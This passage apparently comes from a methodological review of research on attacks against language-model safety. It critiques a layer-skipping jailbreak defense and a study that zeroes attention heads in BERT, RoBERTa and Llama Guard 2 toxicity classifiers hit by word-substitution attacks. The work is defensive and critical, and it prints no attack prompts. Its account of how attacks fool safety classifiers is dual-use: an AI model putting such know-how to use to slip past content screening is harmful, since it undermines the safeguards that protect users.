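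The layers as a whole seem to matter more than attention alone. But a truncated or incoherent reply counted as stopping a jailbreak, so a method that just broke the model would also have scored well. The results on ordinary prompts don't rule this out, because the method skips layers only where a prompt resembles a jailbreak and probably skipped fewer for ordinary prompts. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen layers would be a fairer comparison.

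### Vulnerable heads in toxicity classifiers

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, directly tested attention heads on attacked texts. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on Jigsaw, a set of human-written comments, and on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups. They attacked the classifiers by replacing words, kept the successful attacks, and zeroed one head at a time to find which head's removal reduced errors most. They call this activation patching, but it is zero ablation because they copied no activations from a clean run. They also tested Llama Guard 2, a language model that screens text for safety.

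| Classifier and data | Most important head, clean texts | Most harmful head, attacked texts | Accuracy gained by zeroing it | Gain from zeroing five heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | Layer 9, head 5 | Layer 9, head 5 | 50.5 points | 84.9 points |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | Layer 6, head 1 | Layer 6, head 1 | 70.4 points | 76.7 points |
| BERT, ToxiGen | Layer 11, head 2 | Layer 9, head 5 | 23.6 points | 34.1 points |
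| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | Layer 4, head 1 | Layer 6, head 1 | 23.5 points | 38.9 points |
| Llama Guard 2, ToxiGen | Layer 13, head 18 | Layer 1, head 29 | 37.3 points | – |

These are interventions, and for BERT and RoBERTa, heads chosen on half of the attacked texts worked equally well on the other half, to within one point. Performance on clean Jigsaw comments fell by at most 0.6 points when only 7.9% of them were toxic. But on a half-toxic test set, zeroing the top head lowered performance by 5.0 points for BERT and 11.6 for RoBERTa.

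That contrast suggests a simpler explanation for the large Jigsaw gains. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that the top heads there detect toxicity, so zeroing them should make the classifier predict "non-toxic" more often. The attack on BERT succeeded on 5,026 comments from a pool with only 583 toxic ones, so predicting "non-toxic" every time would be correct for at least 88% of them. For RoBERTa, the figure is at least 76%. The gains from zeroing five heads are close to these numbers. Much of the recovery may therefore come from predicting "non-toxic" more often in general, rather than from reversing the attack's specific effects.

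The ToxiGen gains are harder to explain this way, because about half of the texts in the attacked pool were toxic. A better test for both datasets would be to zero the head on each attacked text and on its clean original, then compare the changes in the lead, as with "Tuesday".

The table also gives some evidence about whether the computation moved to other parts of the network. On Jigsaw, the same head mattered most before and after the attack, so the attack seems to work through a component the classifier already used. In Llama Guard 2, the ten most important heads for clean texts were all in layers 7 to 14, and none of them was among the ten most harmful for attacked texts. Different heads may be involved there, but only changing the words can show which words the model relies on.
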